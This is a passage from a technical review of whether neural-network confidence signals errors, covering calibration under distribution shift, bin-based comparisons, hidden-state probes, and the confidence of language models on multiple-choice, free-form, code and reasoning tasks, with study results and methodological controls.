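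The improvement under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A single temperature applies to every input, so lowering confidence enough for changed images can make it too low for familiar ones. For ensembles, adding the texture images often made calibration worse on both changed and familiar images. Calibrating each network separately before averaging their predictions worked better.

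Density-aware calibration, a more flexible approach, adjusts confidence according to how unusual each input is. It changes the temperature using distances to similar training examples. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped substantially on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many other datasets.

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) proposes a related method that moves the network's output towards a fallback prediction as the Mahalanobis distance of the features from the training data increases. The user can choose the fallback, and the default is based on the network's average outputs on its training data. The method learns how quickly to reduce reliance on the network from ordinary validation inputs, which already vary in distance, so it needs no OOD examples.

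Ziomek and colleagues report better calibration under shift, with competitive results on familiar inputs. Their method depends on distance predicting errors, so it would do little where features overlap, as with the dogs and cats in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment. Where distance does predict errors, this kind of correction can give different confidences to two inputs with identical logits, which temperature scaling cannot do.

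## What comparing behaviour across confidence bins can show

Researchers also use confidence bins to study what happens inside a network. They may find that when confidence is high, some activations are stronger or an explanation highlights a smaller part of the image. Whether this shows that the activation or the explanation reveals errors depends on which predictions they compared.

The usual design has four steps:

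1. Run the network on inputs with a known source and true class, and record the confidence of each prediction.
2. Measure another quantity for each prediction, such as the strength of an activation or a distance between feature vectors.
3. Sort the predictions into confidence bins and label each one as correct, misclassified or OOD.
4. Compare the quantity between groups.

An across-bin comparison contrasts high-confidence predictions with low-confidence ones, while a within-bin comparison contrasts right and wrong predictions that have about the same confidence. Only the within-bin comparison can show that the quantity being compared contains information about error that confidence lacks.

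### Why a difference between bins may only restate confidence

If an activation equals 10 for every high-confidence prediction and 6 for every low-confidence one, whether the prediction is right or wrong, it adds no information beyond the confidence bin. Yet with the counts in the earlier two-bin table, it would average 9.6 for correct predictions, 7.2 for misclassified inputs and 6.8 for OOD inputs. The averages differ only because a larger share of the correct predictions is in the high-confidence bin. Comparing right and wrong predictions therefore can't show whether an activation adds information beyond confidence unless confidence is held fixed.

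In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) compared four correctly classified eye scans of one disease with four misclassified scans of the same disease. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the predicted class. The highlighted areas were more scattered on the misclassified scans. But the correct predictions had confidences between 0.89 and 0.96, while the wrong ones had 0.94, 0.73, 0.57 and 0.54. Only one wrong prediction was as confident as the correct ones, so the scatter may reflect low confidence rather than error. Sherifi and colleagues present the comparison as qualitative.

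The overlap with confidence is even stronger when the quantity comes from the softmax output itself. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, averaged the softmax outputs of a network's correct predictions to get a centre for each class. They then measured how far each new softmax output was from the centre of its predicted class. The table shows how many inputs were at a distance of 0.05 or more:

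| Network trained on | Inputs | Share at 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.2% |
| MNIST | MNIST digits | 8.2% |
| MNIST | Digits from another handwriting dataset | 32.2% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 61.3% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.0% |

For the MNIST network, the distance grows as the inputs look less like its training data, but confidence would probably show nearly the same pattern. If a centre gave its own class a probability of exactly 1, its distance from a prediction with confidence $c$ would be between $1.05(1-c)$ and $1.41(1-c)$, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes. A distance of 0.05 would then correspond to a confidence between 0.953 and 0.965. The real centres give their own class a probability slightly below 1, so this correspondence is approximate.

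In rare cases, the class with the nearest centre differs from the predicted class. For one image of a 6, the MNIST network gave probabilities of 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5, but its output was slightly closer to the centre for 5. When Sikar and colleagues grouped about 59,000 correctly classified digits by their softmax outputs, only two were assigned to the wrong class. To show that the distance adds anything useful, they would need to compare it with a plain confidence threshold.

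Distance to a centre also shares a weakness of confidence, because wrong predictions can score as well as correct ones. Every prediction for a letter is wrong, yet 38.7% of the letters were within 0.05 of a centre. One handwritten z was only 0.009 from the centre for 2.

### Right and wrong at similar confidence

A within-bin comparison gave a much more informative result for VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. From two photographs, it predicts the depth of each pixel and the camera positions. It also outputs a learned confidence for each pixel, which describes the predicted points, not the camera positions. This confidence is not a softmax probability, so the results are not direct evidence about softmax confidence, but the same design would work for a classifier.

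In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested VGGT on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs in which people had marked matching points. If the predicted camera positions are right, the match for each point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. The researchers counted a pair as a failure when the median distance from these lines exceeded 50 pixels, which happened for 34.9% of pairs.

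They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict failure from VGGT's internal activations. They always tested it on categories of photograph left out of its training data. Across all pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's confidence. The next table groups the pairs by confidence quartile. The failure rates for the middle two quartiles are calculated from the rates the paper gives for the top and bottom quartiles, the top half, and the whole set.

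| Quartile of confidence | Failure rate | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 64% | 47% | 90% |
| Second | about 51% | 61% | 91% |
| Third | about 18% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest | 6% | 57% | 82% |

Failures were about ten times as common in the lowest confidence quartile as in the highest, so confidence is a useful warning. Within each quartile, however, confidence ranked failures little better than chance. This is partly because binning removes most of the variation in confidence, so it doesn't mean that confidence was useless overall. Based on the failure rates, knowing only a pair's quartile would give an AUROC of about 79%, so the exact confidence adds hardly anything.

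The probe's values are much harder to explain by confidence. Within each quartile, the remaining variation in confidence gave an AUROC of at most 64%, compared with 82% to 92% for the probe. Adding confidence to the probe did not change its overall AUROC of 93.5%. Pairs with similar confidence therefore differed in their chance of failure, as they would in a classifier with grouping loss, and the activations contained information about that difference.

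Unlike VGGT's confidence, the probe was trained on examples of failure, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Srinivasan and Nordström trained classifiers on VGGT's outputs in the same way. A classifier that used all of the outputs, including the camera positions and every confidence statistic, reached only 77.7%. They also repeated the study on a second reconstruction network, π³, which failed on 27% of the pairs in its most confident half. Its confidence scored 52.8% at ranking those failures, while a probe on its activations scored 92.7%.

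The probe trained on the difficult pairs did not detect every kind of failure. On indoor scenes, most of VGGT's failures came from cameras that were very close together, where the direction between them is hard to determine. The probe's AUROC on these failures was 44% to 48%, no better than chance. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached about 91%, so the activations contained information about these failures that the first probe did not detect.

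Holding confidence fixed can also produce a misleading difference. Under the simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues, with ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and cosine 0.6 has about the same confidence as one of length 7 and cosine 0.9. If the features of wrong predictions in a bin point less directly towards the predicted class, they must be longer to reach the same confidence. A researcher who measured only length might conclude that long features cause errors.

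### Comparing two kinds of failure

The same method can hold something other than confidence fixed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their confidence score was a probe's estimate of the chance that the final answer was correct, based on the models' hidden states, the internal activations produced as a model generates text.

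To find out how each solution had failed, they restarted the model from several points along it and counted how often it reached the right answer. In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. In another type, which the paper calls a PIT, success was possible until one step put it out of reach. The probe missed a wrong solution if it gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct:

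| Model | PITs missed | Near misses missed | Difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.4% | 49.0% | 22.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 81.5% | 46.6% | 34.9 points | 12.5 points |

PITs may also differ from near misses in other ways, such as how hard the problem was. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared the two types within bins of the highest success rate found at any point in the solution. These bins reflect how solvable the problem was for the model, not how confident it was. The last column comes from a statistical model that also accounts for the length of the solution, the position of the answer and the difficulty of the problem. Most of the original difference disappeared. The remaining difference for the smaller model was below 8 points, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

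Capability gaps, a third type of failure, could not be compared in this way. The model's highest success rate was 10% or less from the start in a capability gap, but above 10% by definition in PITs and near misses, so no solvability bin could contain both a capability gap and one of the other types. Confidence bins can have the same problem if, for instance, all the OOD inputs have lower confidence than any correct prediction.

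The direction of the difference also depended on the probe. For the larger model, the original probe gave a random PIT a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained differently, did so 40% of the time. The probes differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal, but it does show that a difference in a probe's scores may come from the probe's training as well as from the network.

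### How the counts can mislead

Accurate networks make few errors, and very few with high confidence. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report in *CropCop* that a compact 120-class plant-health classifier made 252 errors on 16,363 test images. Its confidence was above 0.95 on 82 of those errors, above 0.99 on 18, and above 0.999 on none.

These are counts of errors, and the paper doesn't say how many predictions in total were above each value. It does give coverage and accuracy at four confidence thresholds, from which one can work out the error rates in five bands:

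| Predictions, from most to least confident | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 79.7% | 13,045 | 42 | 0.3% |
| Next 10.2% | 1,665 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Next 4.9% | 805 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Next 3.1% | 504 | 44 | 8.7% |
| Last 2.1% | 344 | 157 | 46% |

If both analyses used the same confidence measure, between 15,500 and 16,000 predictions were above 0.95. About 0.5% of those were wrong, though they included a third of all the errors. The absence of errors above 0.999 is harder to interpret without knowing how many predictions were that confident. If there were 3,000, the true error rate among them would probably be below 0.1%. If there were only 300, it could be as high as 1%.

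The second and third bands together contain nine errors, so comparing the activations for these errors with those for 2,461 correct predictions would mostly measure the peculiarities of nine images. VGGT's highest quartile has a similar problem, with about 14 failures. Moving one of them from the best possible rank to the worst would change the AUROC by 7 points. A standard approximation gives the probe's AUROC of 82% a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 96%.

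Choosing bin edges after seeing the results can make the bins look more informative than they are. Testing five separate bins for a difference at the usual 5% level gives a 23% chance of finding at least one where none exists, and moving the edges until a difference appears raises that chance further. Sikar and colleagues propose setting each class's distance threshold at the smallest distance of any wrong prediction. No error can lie inside that threshold on the data used to set it, but on new data with equally many errors and the same spread of distances, about one error per class would.

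Ahmed and Abbas set their confidence thresholds using separate validation images. But they discovered only while examining the errors that recall on fruit images was 7 points lower than with a larger network, so they rightly call that finding exploratory.

**Bins can differ in image category and difficulty.** VGGT failed on 27% of pairs showing buildings or textures and 74% of those showing the sky. If the high-confidence bin contained mostly buildings and the low-confidence bin mostly sky, their activations would differ even if no activation was related to failure. Srinivasan and Nordström therefore compared the probe with confidence within each category that had enough pairs. The probe did better in all but one, where both reached 92%.

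A bin's error rate depends on how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs researchers choose to include, as in the invented two-bin table. For the MNIST network, adding the 2,860 letters raises the error rate within 0.05 of a class centre from 0.16% to 2.1%.

The choice of dataset matters as much. About 9% of the misclassified digits were within 0.05 of a centre, compared with 39% of the letters and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. OOD inputs would therefore seem more likely than misclassified digits to get high confidence in a test that used letters, and less likely in one that used photographs. The digits were the network's training images, so the 9% figure might be different for new digits.

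Confidence can still predict failures within a bin that is too wide. Among the half of pairs on which VGGT was most confident, confidence separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 69.9%, compared with 64% and 57% in the two quartiles that make up this half. Any quantity that only tracked confidence would therefore appear to detect failures within the wider bin.

The top softmax bin covers an especially wide range of logit gaps. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 means the top logit leads by 2.2, while a confidence of 0.999 means it leads by 6.9. If correct predictions cluster near 0.999 and errors lie closer to 0.9, activations that scale the logits will differ between the two groups within the same bin. Matching each error with correct predictions that have nearly the same logit gap would avoid this.

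### Controls for a sound comparison

A study that compares bins should report:

- **The counts in each bin**, separately for correct, misclassified and OOD predictions, and the smallest group it will compare. In one check, Subhnil and colleagues used only groups with at least 30 near misses. The probe missed PITs more often in all five such groups for the smaller model and in seven of eight for the larger.
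- **How well confidence separates right from wrong inside each bin.** An AUROC close to 50% suggests that the bin is narrow enough, provided it contains enough errors to measure.
- **What the researchers decided in advance**, including the bin edges, the layer they examined and the smallest difference that would matter. The layer can change the result completely. The AUROC of a probe on VGGT was 69% after block 11 of the part that combines the two photographs and 93% after block 15.
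- **How they kept related inputs apart.** When Subhnil and colleagues let solutions to the same problem appear in both the training and the test data, the controlled difference for the smaller model rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points, enough to pass their 8-point minimum.
- **Results with shuffled or irrelevant information.** The VGGT probe fell to 51.6% when the researchers shuffled the failure labels, and a probe given only the size and shape of the images scored 49.8%.
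- **The same comparison with other likely causes held fixed.** Photographs that barely overlap are harder for VGGT, so Srinivasan and Nordström repeated the test on 302 pairs of landmark photographs with almost no overlap. The probe reached 89.5% and confidence 79.2%, though only 20 of the pairs were failures.
- **Separate results for each OOD dataset**, with the number of inputs from each, so that readers can recalculate the error rates for the mix they expect.

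## Whether confidence warns of error in language models

An image classifier computes one softmax per image, over a fixed list of classes, while a language model computes one for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A 200-token answer comes with 200 softmax confidences, none of which is the probability that the answer is right. Researchers have to choose which number to treat as the model's confidence, and whether confidence warns of error depends heavily on that choice.

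### Four meanings of confidence

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Take the softmax probability of each token the model writes, usually averaged over the answer | The model's probabilities |
| Answer probability | On a multiple-choice question, take the softmax probability of the letter the model picks | The model's probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number, such as 95% | Only the text |
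| Agreement | Sample several answers and count how many match | Several runs |

Only token probability and answer probability are softmax confidences. Stated confidence is text the model generates, and a model could write "95%" while giving those characters a low softmax probability. Papers use "confidence" for more than one of these measures, so readers can easily mistake a finding about stated confidence for one about softmax confidence.

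Scoring a whole answer means combining its token probabilities, and every rule for doing so has a problem with length. Multiplying them gives the probability of the answer but penalises long answers. The product is 0.36 for 20 tokens at 0.95 each, but only 0.13 for 200 tokens at 0.99 each. Averaging removes this penalty but can hide the token that matters. If one of those 200 tokens drops to 0.10, the geometric mean only falls from 0.990 to 0.979, even if that token is a minus sign on which the answer depends.

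The same answer can also have many wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model that splits its probability among such wordings gives each one a low probability, even if it gives almost none to any other president. Image classifiers avoid this problem because each class appears only once in their list of possible answers.

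The boundary of the training data is also much less clear for language models. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, so a photograph of a bicycle plainly falls outside them. A language model trains on a huge, varied collection of text, and its vocabulary can spell any answer. Researchers who call a language model's inputs OOD therefore tend to mean something narrower, such as programming tasks given to an error predictor trained only on trivia. Most studies just try to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the source of the question.

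### Multiple choice before and after chat training

Multiple-choice questions come closest to image classification, because each option has a letter that is usually a single token. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text, on a wide range of such questions. The models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's answer probabilities were well calibrated, even on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

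The result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell markedly, and the largest model chose that option too rarely even after 20 solved examples. They point out that a model can do well on ordinary multiple choice just by comparing the options. Critics find the same limitation in image classifiers, where softmax compares the known classes and cannot reject them all.

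Training a model to be a chat assistant can also make its confidence match its accuracy less closely. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer, and found them badly miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly showed that the pretrained model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy closely, and that post-training made the match much worse.

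If one temperature can undo most of the damage, chat training may have enlarged the gaps between logits without destroying the information in them. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models, using five multiple-choice datasets and two wordings of the prompt. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not significant). But answer probability still ranked errors, and it generally did so better in more accurate models:

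| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Part of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because Falcon 7B did little better than random guessing, and no score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral had similar accuracy and their AUROCs differed by 14 points, so accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation in AUROC.

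Lucky guesses may also explain a result that puzzled Plaut and colleagues. The average AUROC was only 57.9% on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or a blank refers to, compared with 67.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage. Average accuracy was about the same (59% and 58%), so they concluded that WinoGrande was not harder overall and suggested that its trick questions lowered the AUROC. But WinoGrande has two options per question, while HellaSwag has four. If a model either can answer a question or picks at random, about 69% of the correct answers on WinoGrande would be lucky guesses, compared with 24% on HellaSwag. Even a score that perfectly identified the guesses would then have an AUROC of only about 66% on WinoGrande, compared with 88% on HellaSwag.

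Plaut and colleagues also used answer probability to decide when a model should abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2, with the total scaled so that a perfect score was 100. If the probabilities were accurate, Chow's rule would be to answer whenever the probability exceeded two thirds. An overconfident model would assign probabilities above that threshold to many wrong answers, so they chose a threshold for each model using 20 labelled questions. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Llama 2 7B improved from −78.5 to −6.6, which was still below the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining.

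They expect answer probability to become a better warning of error as models improve. They are extrapolating from a group of models whose strongest member, GPT-4 Turbo, is now far behind the best. The models were also told to give only a letter, whereas many newer models write out their reasoning first. The letter's probability then depends on that reasoning and may be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

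### Turning a free-form answer into a choice

Kadavath and colleagues applied answer probability to free-form questions by having the model evaluate its own answer. The model first writes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, that answer, and two options, (A) true and (B) false. The softmax probability of (A), which they call P(True), is a single number for the whole answer, so the answer's length and wording don't directly affect the calculation.

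"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short answers, but less on programs and worked solutions. The models were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own answers.

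A further method predicts success before the model has answered. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share that would be correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". It is not a softmax confidence over tokens but a second score that learns from examples of success and failure, like the probe on VGGT. The table gives its AUROC for telling questions the model usually answers correctly from the rest:

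| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic as well. A developer could therefore use such a predictor to rank unfamiliar questions before trusting its probabilities. On the other tasks, however, even the ranking was much weaker without training on the task itself.

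### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

Many deployed models return only text, so developers often have to choose between asking for a stated confidence and sampling several answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) compared the two on the language model that Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device.

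Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on 2,900 factual questions, and 67.9% of its answers were wrong and stated with at least 80% confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.47, no better than chance. Three other models of similar size scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't specific to Apple's model. Apple's interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, so the study can't show whether softmax confidence would have done better.

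Other visible features of the answers gave readers little help in spotting confident errors. Pandey and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell confident correct answers from confident wrong ones using 15 such features, including length, hedging words and readability. The better one reached an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

Agreement between samples worked much better. On two sets of free-form questions, Pandey and colleagues compared each signal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones:

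| Signal | Trivia | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

They then built a rule that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions. It gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones, compared with 44 right and 59 wrong without the rule. The rule therefore removed 54 errors but also 20 correct answers, and it required five times as much computation.

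On 76 questions with false premises, such as those about things that don't exist, the rule cut confident invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. Some of that improvement may come from how often the rule abstains, since it also withheld 72% of the ordinary factual answers.

Measuring agreement requires a way to decide when two answers match. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy is 1.28 over the four wordings but only 0.33 over the two meanings, because most of the variation is in wording. Like any measure of agreement, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.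 The five-sample check that Pandey and colleagues used is a simpler, related measure.

Stated confidence also failed to warn of error when small Qwen and Llama models solved short arithmetic problems. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, asked the models for a confidence score in a fixed format. The scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at those ends were indistinguishable.

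These findings concern small models and don't establish that stated confidence is useless in larger ones. They do show that developers shouldn't assume stated confidence is informative without testing it on their own model.

### Programs that fail with high token probability

Code is a good test of token probability because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four openly available coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. It compared the average token probability of passing and failing programs, then checked whether the most confident programs passed more often. The table shows four of the twelve pairings of model and task set, chosen to show the range of results. MBPP+ contains 378 introductory tasks, and BigCodeBench contains 1,140 harder tasks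 that use many software libraries.

| Model and tasks | Average when passing | Average when failing | Pass rate | Pass rate of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.925 | 0.919 | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.924 | 0.922 | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.943 | 0.956 | 6.5% | 0% |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 0.897 | 0.920 | 8.2% | 0% |

Token probability may be useful even when the averages are close. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, they differed by only 0.006, yet selecting the most confident tenth of programs raised the pass rate by 20 points. That tenth contains only 38 programs, 25 of which passed, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

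On BigCodeBench, high token probability was a sign of failure for two of the models. The most confident tenth of each model's programs contained none that passed, while a random tenth would have contained about seven for CodeLlama and about nine for QwenCoder. This may be because some failing outputs were repetitive or very short, which would make their tokens easy to predict. Consistent with this, confidence varied far more among failing programs than among passing ones, but Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test the explanation. For the other two models on the same tasks, selecting confident programs helped modestly.

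Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program, in case an error lowered confidence in only one line. The confidence of these tokens separated passing from failing programs somewhat better for some models but followed the same pattern, including the reversal on BigCodeBench. On MBPP+ and another set of short tasks, they tried 17 scores based on the generated programs and six based on the prompt alone. The best of the 17 for each model and task set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but no single score was best for every model and task set. The best of the six usually had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62, though it reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on one task set.

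Agreement between samples was a much weaker signal of error for code than for trivia. Three measures of how similar the sampled programs were had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. Programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does, so comparing their text is a poor way to compare their behaviour. Running the samples on the same inputs and comparing the outputs would be closer to what semantic entropy does for answers in words.

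Recalibration corrected CodeLlama's level of confidence on BigCodeBench but not its ranking of programs, as can also happen with image classifiers. Fitting a curve from average token probability to pass rate lowered the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but predicting the overall pass rate of 6.5% for every program would have scored almost the same.

Training the models to follow instructions raised the average token probability on failing programs, from 0.87 to 0.92 for OpenCoder on MBPP+. It did not clearly change how well token probability ranked OpenCoder's passing programs above its failing ones (AUROC 0.52 before, 0.51 after), and it improved the ranking for DeepSeek-Coder, from 0.44 to 0.57. This fits the evidence from multiple-choice questions that post-training can raise confidence without removing its information about correctness, though here there was little to begin with.

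Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. The multiple-choice results give some reason to expect confidence to rank outputs better in stronger models. But on MBPP+, OpenCoder, the most accurate of these four models, gained nothing from selecting its most confident programs, so a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is better at warning of errors.

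### Errors inserted into a chain of reasoning

One early mistake in a long answer can make everything after it wrong. Goel and colleagues studied this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replacing the result of one step with a wrong value and letting the model continue. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. For each signal, they checked whether it detected the inserted error and whether it predicted that the error would make the final answer wrong.

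| Signal | Detects the inserted error | Predicts a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability, Llama 3B | 0.574 | 0.417 |
| Low token probability, Llama 8B | 0.622 | 0.411 |
| Probe on internal activations, all models | above 0.98 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The probe detected inserted errors almost perfectly, including kinds it wasn't trained on, but it couldn't predict which of them would spoil the final answer. A monitor based on it could warn of an earlier error but couldn't indicate whether that error had affected the answer.

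The AUROCs of 0.417 and 0.411 seem to show that the Llama models were more confident when an inserted error was going to spoil the answer. One reason to doubt this is the small sample. The reported counts and accuracies suggest about 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of them without an inserted error, so at most about 27 could count as spoiled. With so few, an uninformative score could easily have an AUROC of 0.41.

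The other reason is how Goel and colleagues define a spoiled answer. Their formula counts an answer as spoiled only if the model gets the problem right without the inserted error and wrong with it. Problems that the model gets wrong either way, which are probably most of them, count as not spoiled. If those harder problems have lower token probability, they will push the AUROC below 0.5. Token probability could then be a useful sign of a wrong answer and still appear to do worse than chance.

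### Why one wrong token can leave no trace

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show theoretically, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, that a long output can be wrong even when the model's perplexity is excellent. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct tokens. A log-perplexity of 0 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The paper studies a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones, always writing the more probable bit.

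Suppose that, for some endless string, the model correctly copies the first $N$ bits whatever $N$ is, and gives each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. They prove that for any small $\epsilon$ and every large enough $N$, there is another string of $N$ bits that the model copies wrongly with

$$\text{log-perplexity} < -\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit.
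2. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues covers transformers with most of the usual ways of encoding position. It states that changing a small enough share of the input, while leaving the last symbol alone, hardly changes the output probabilities. In a long string, one bit is a small enough share.
3. The model therefore still writes the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
4. That one bit adds a large penalty to the total, but the average divides the penalty by $N$.

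Suppose the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and every other correct bit 0.999. The log-perplexity is 0.139 for 100 bits, 0.015 for 1,000 and 0.002 for 10,000, although the copy is wrong in all three cases.

Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using strings of zeros and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes assigned probability to ending its answer early.

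Perplexity in this theorem depends on the correct string, which a deployed system doesn't have, but the same argument applies to the model's confidence in its own output. By its second step, the model gives every bit it writes almost the same probability as when it copied the original string correctly, so neither the average token probability nor the lowest one would reveal the mistake. The cause resembles the feature overlap that made dogs hard to tell from cats in image classifiers, because the model produces nearly the same output for two inputs that need different answers.

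The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. It applies only to models that can copy strings of any length, and the length at which the failures begin depends on the model.
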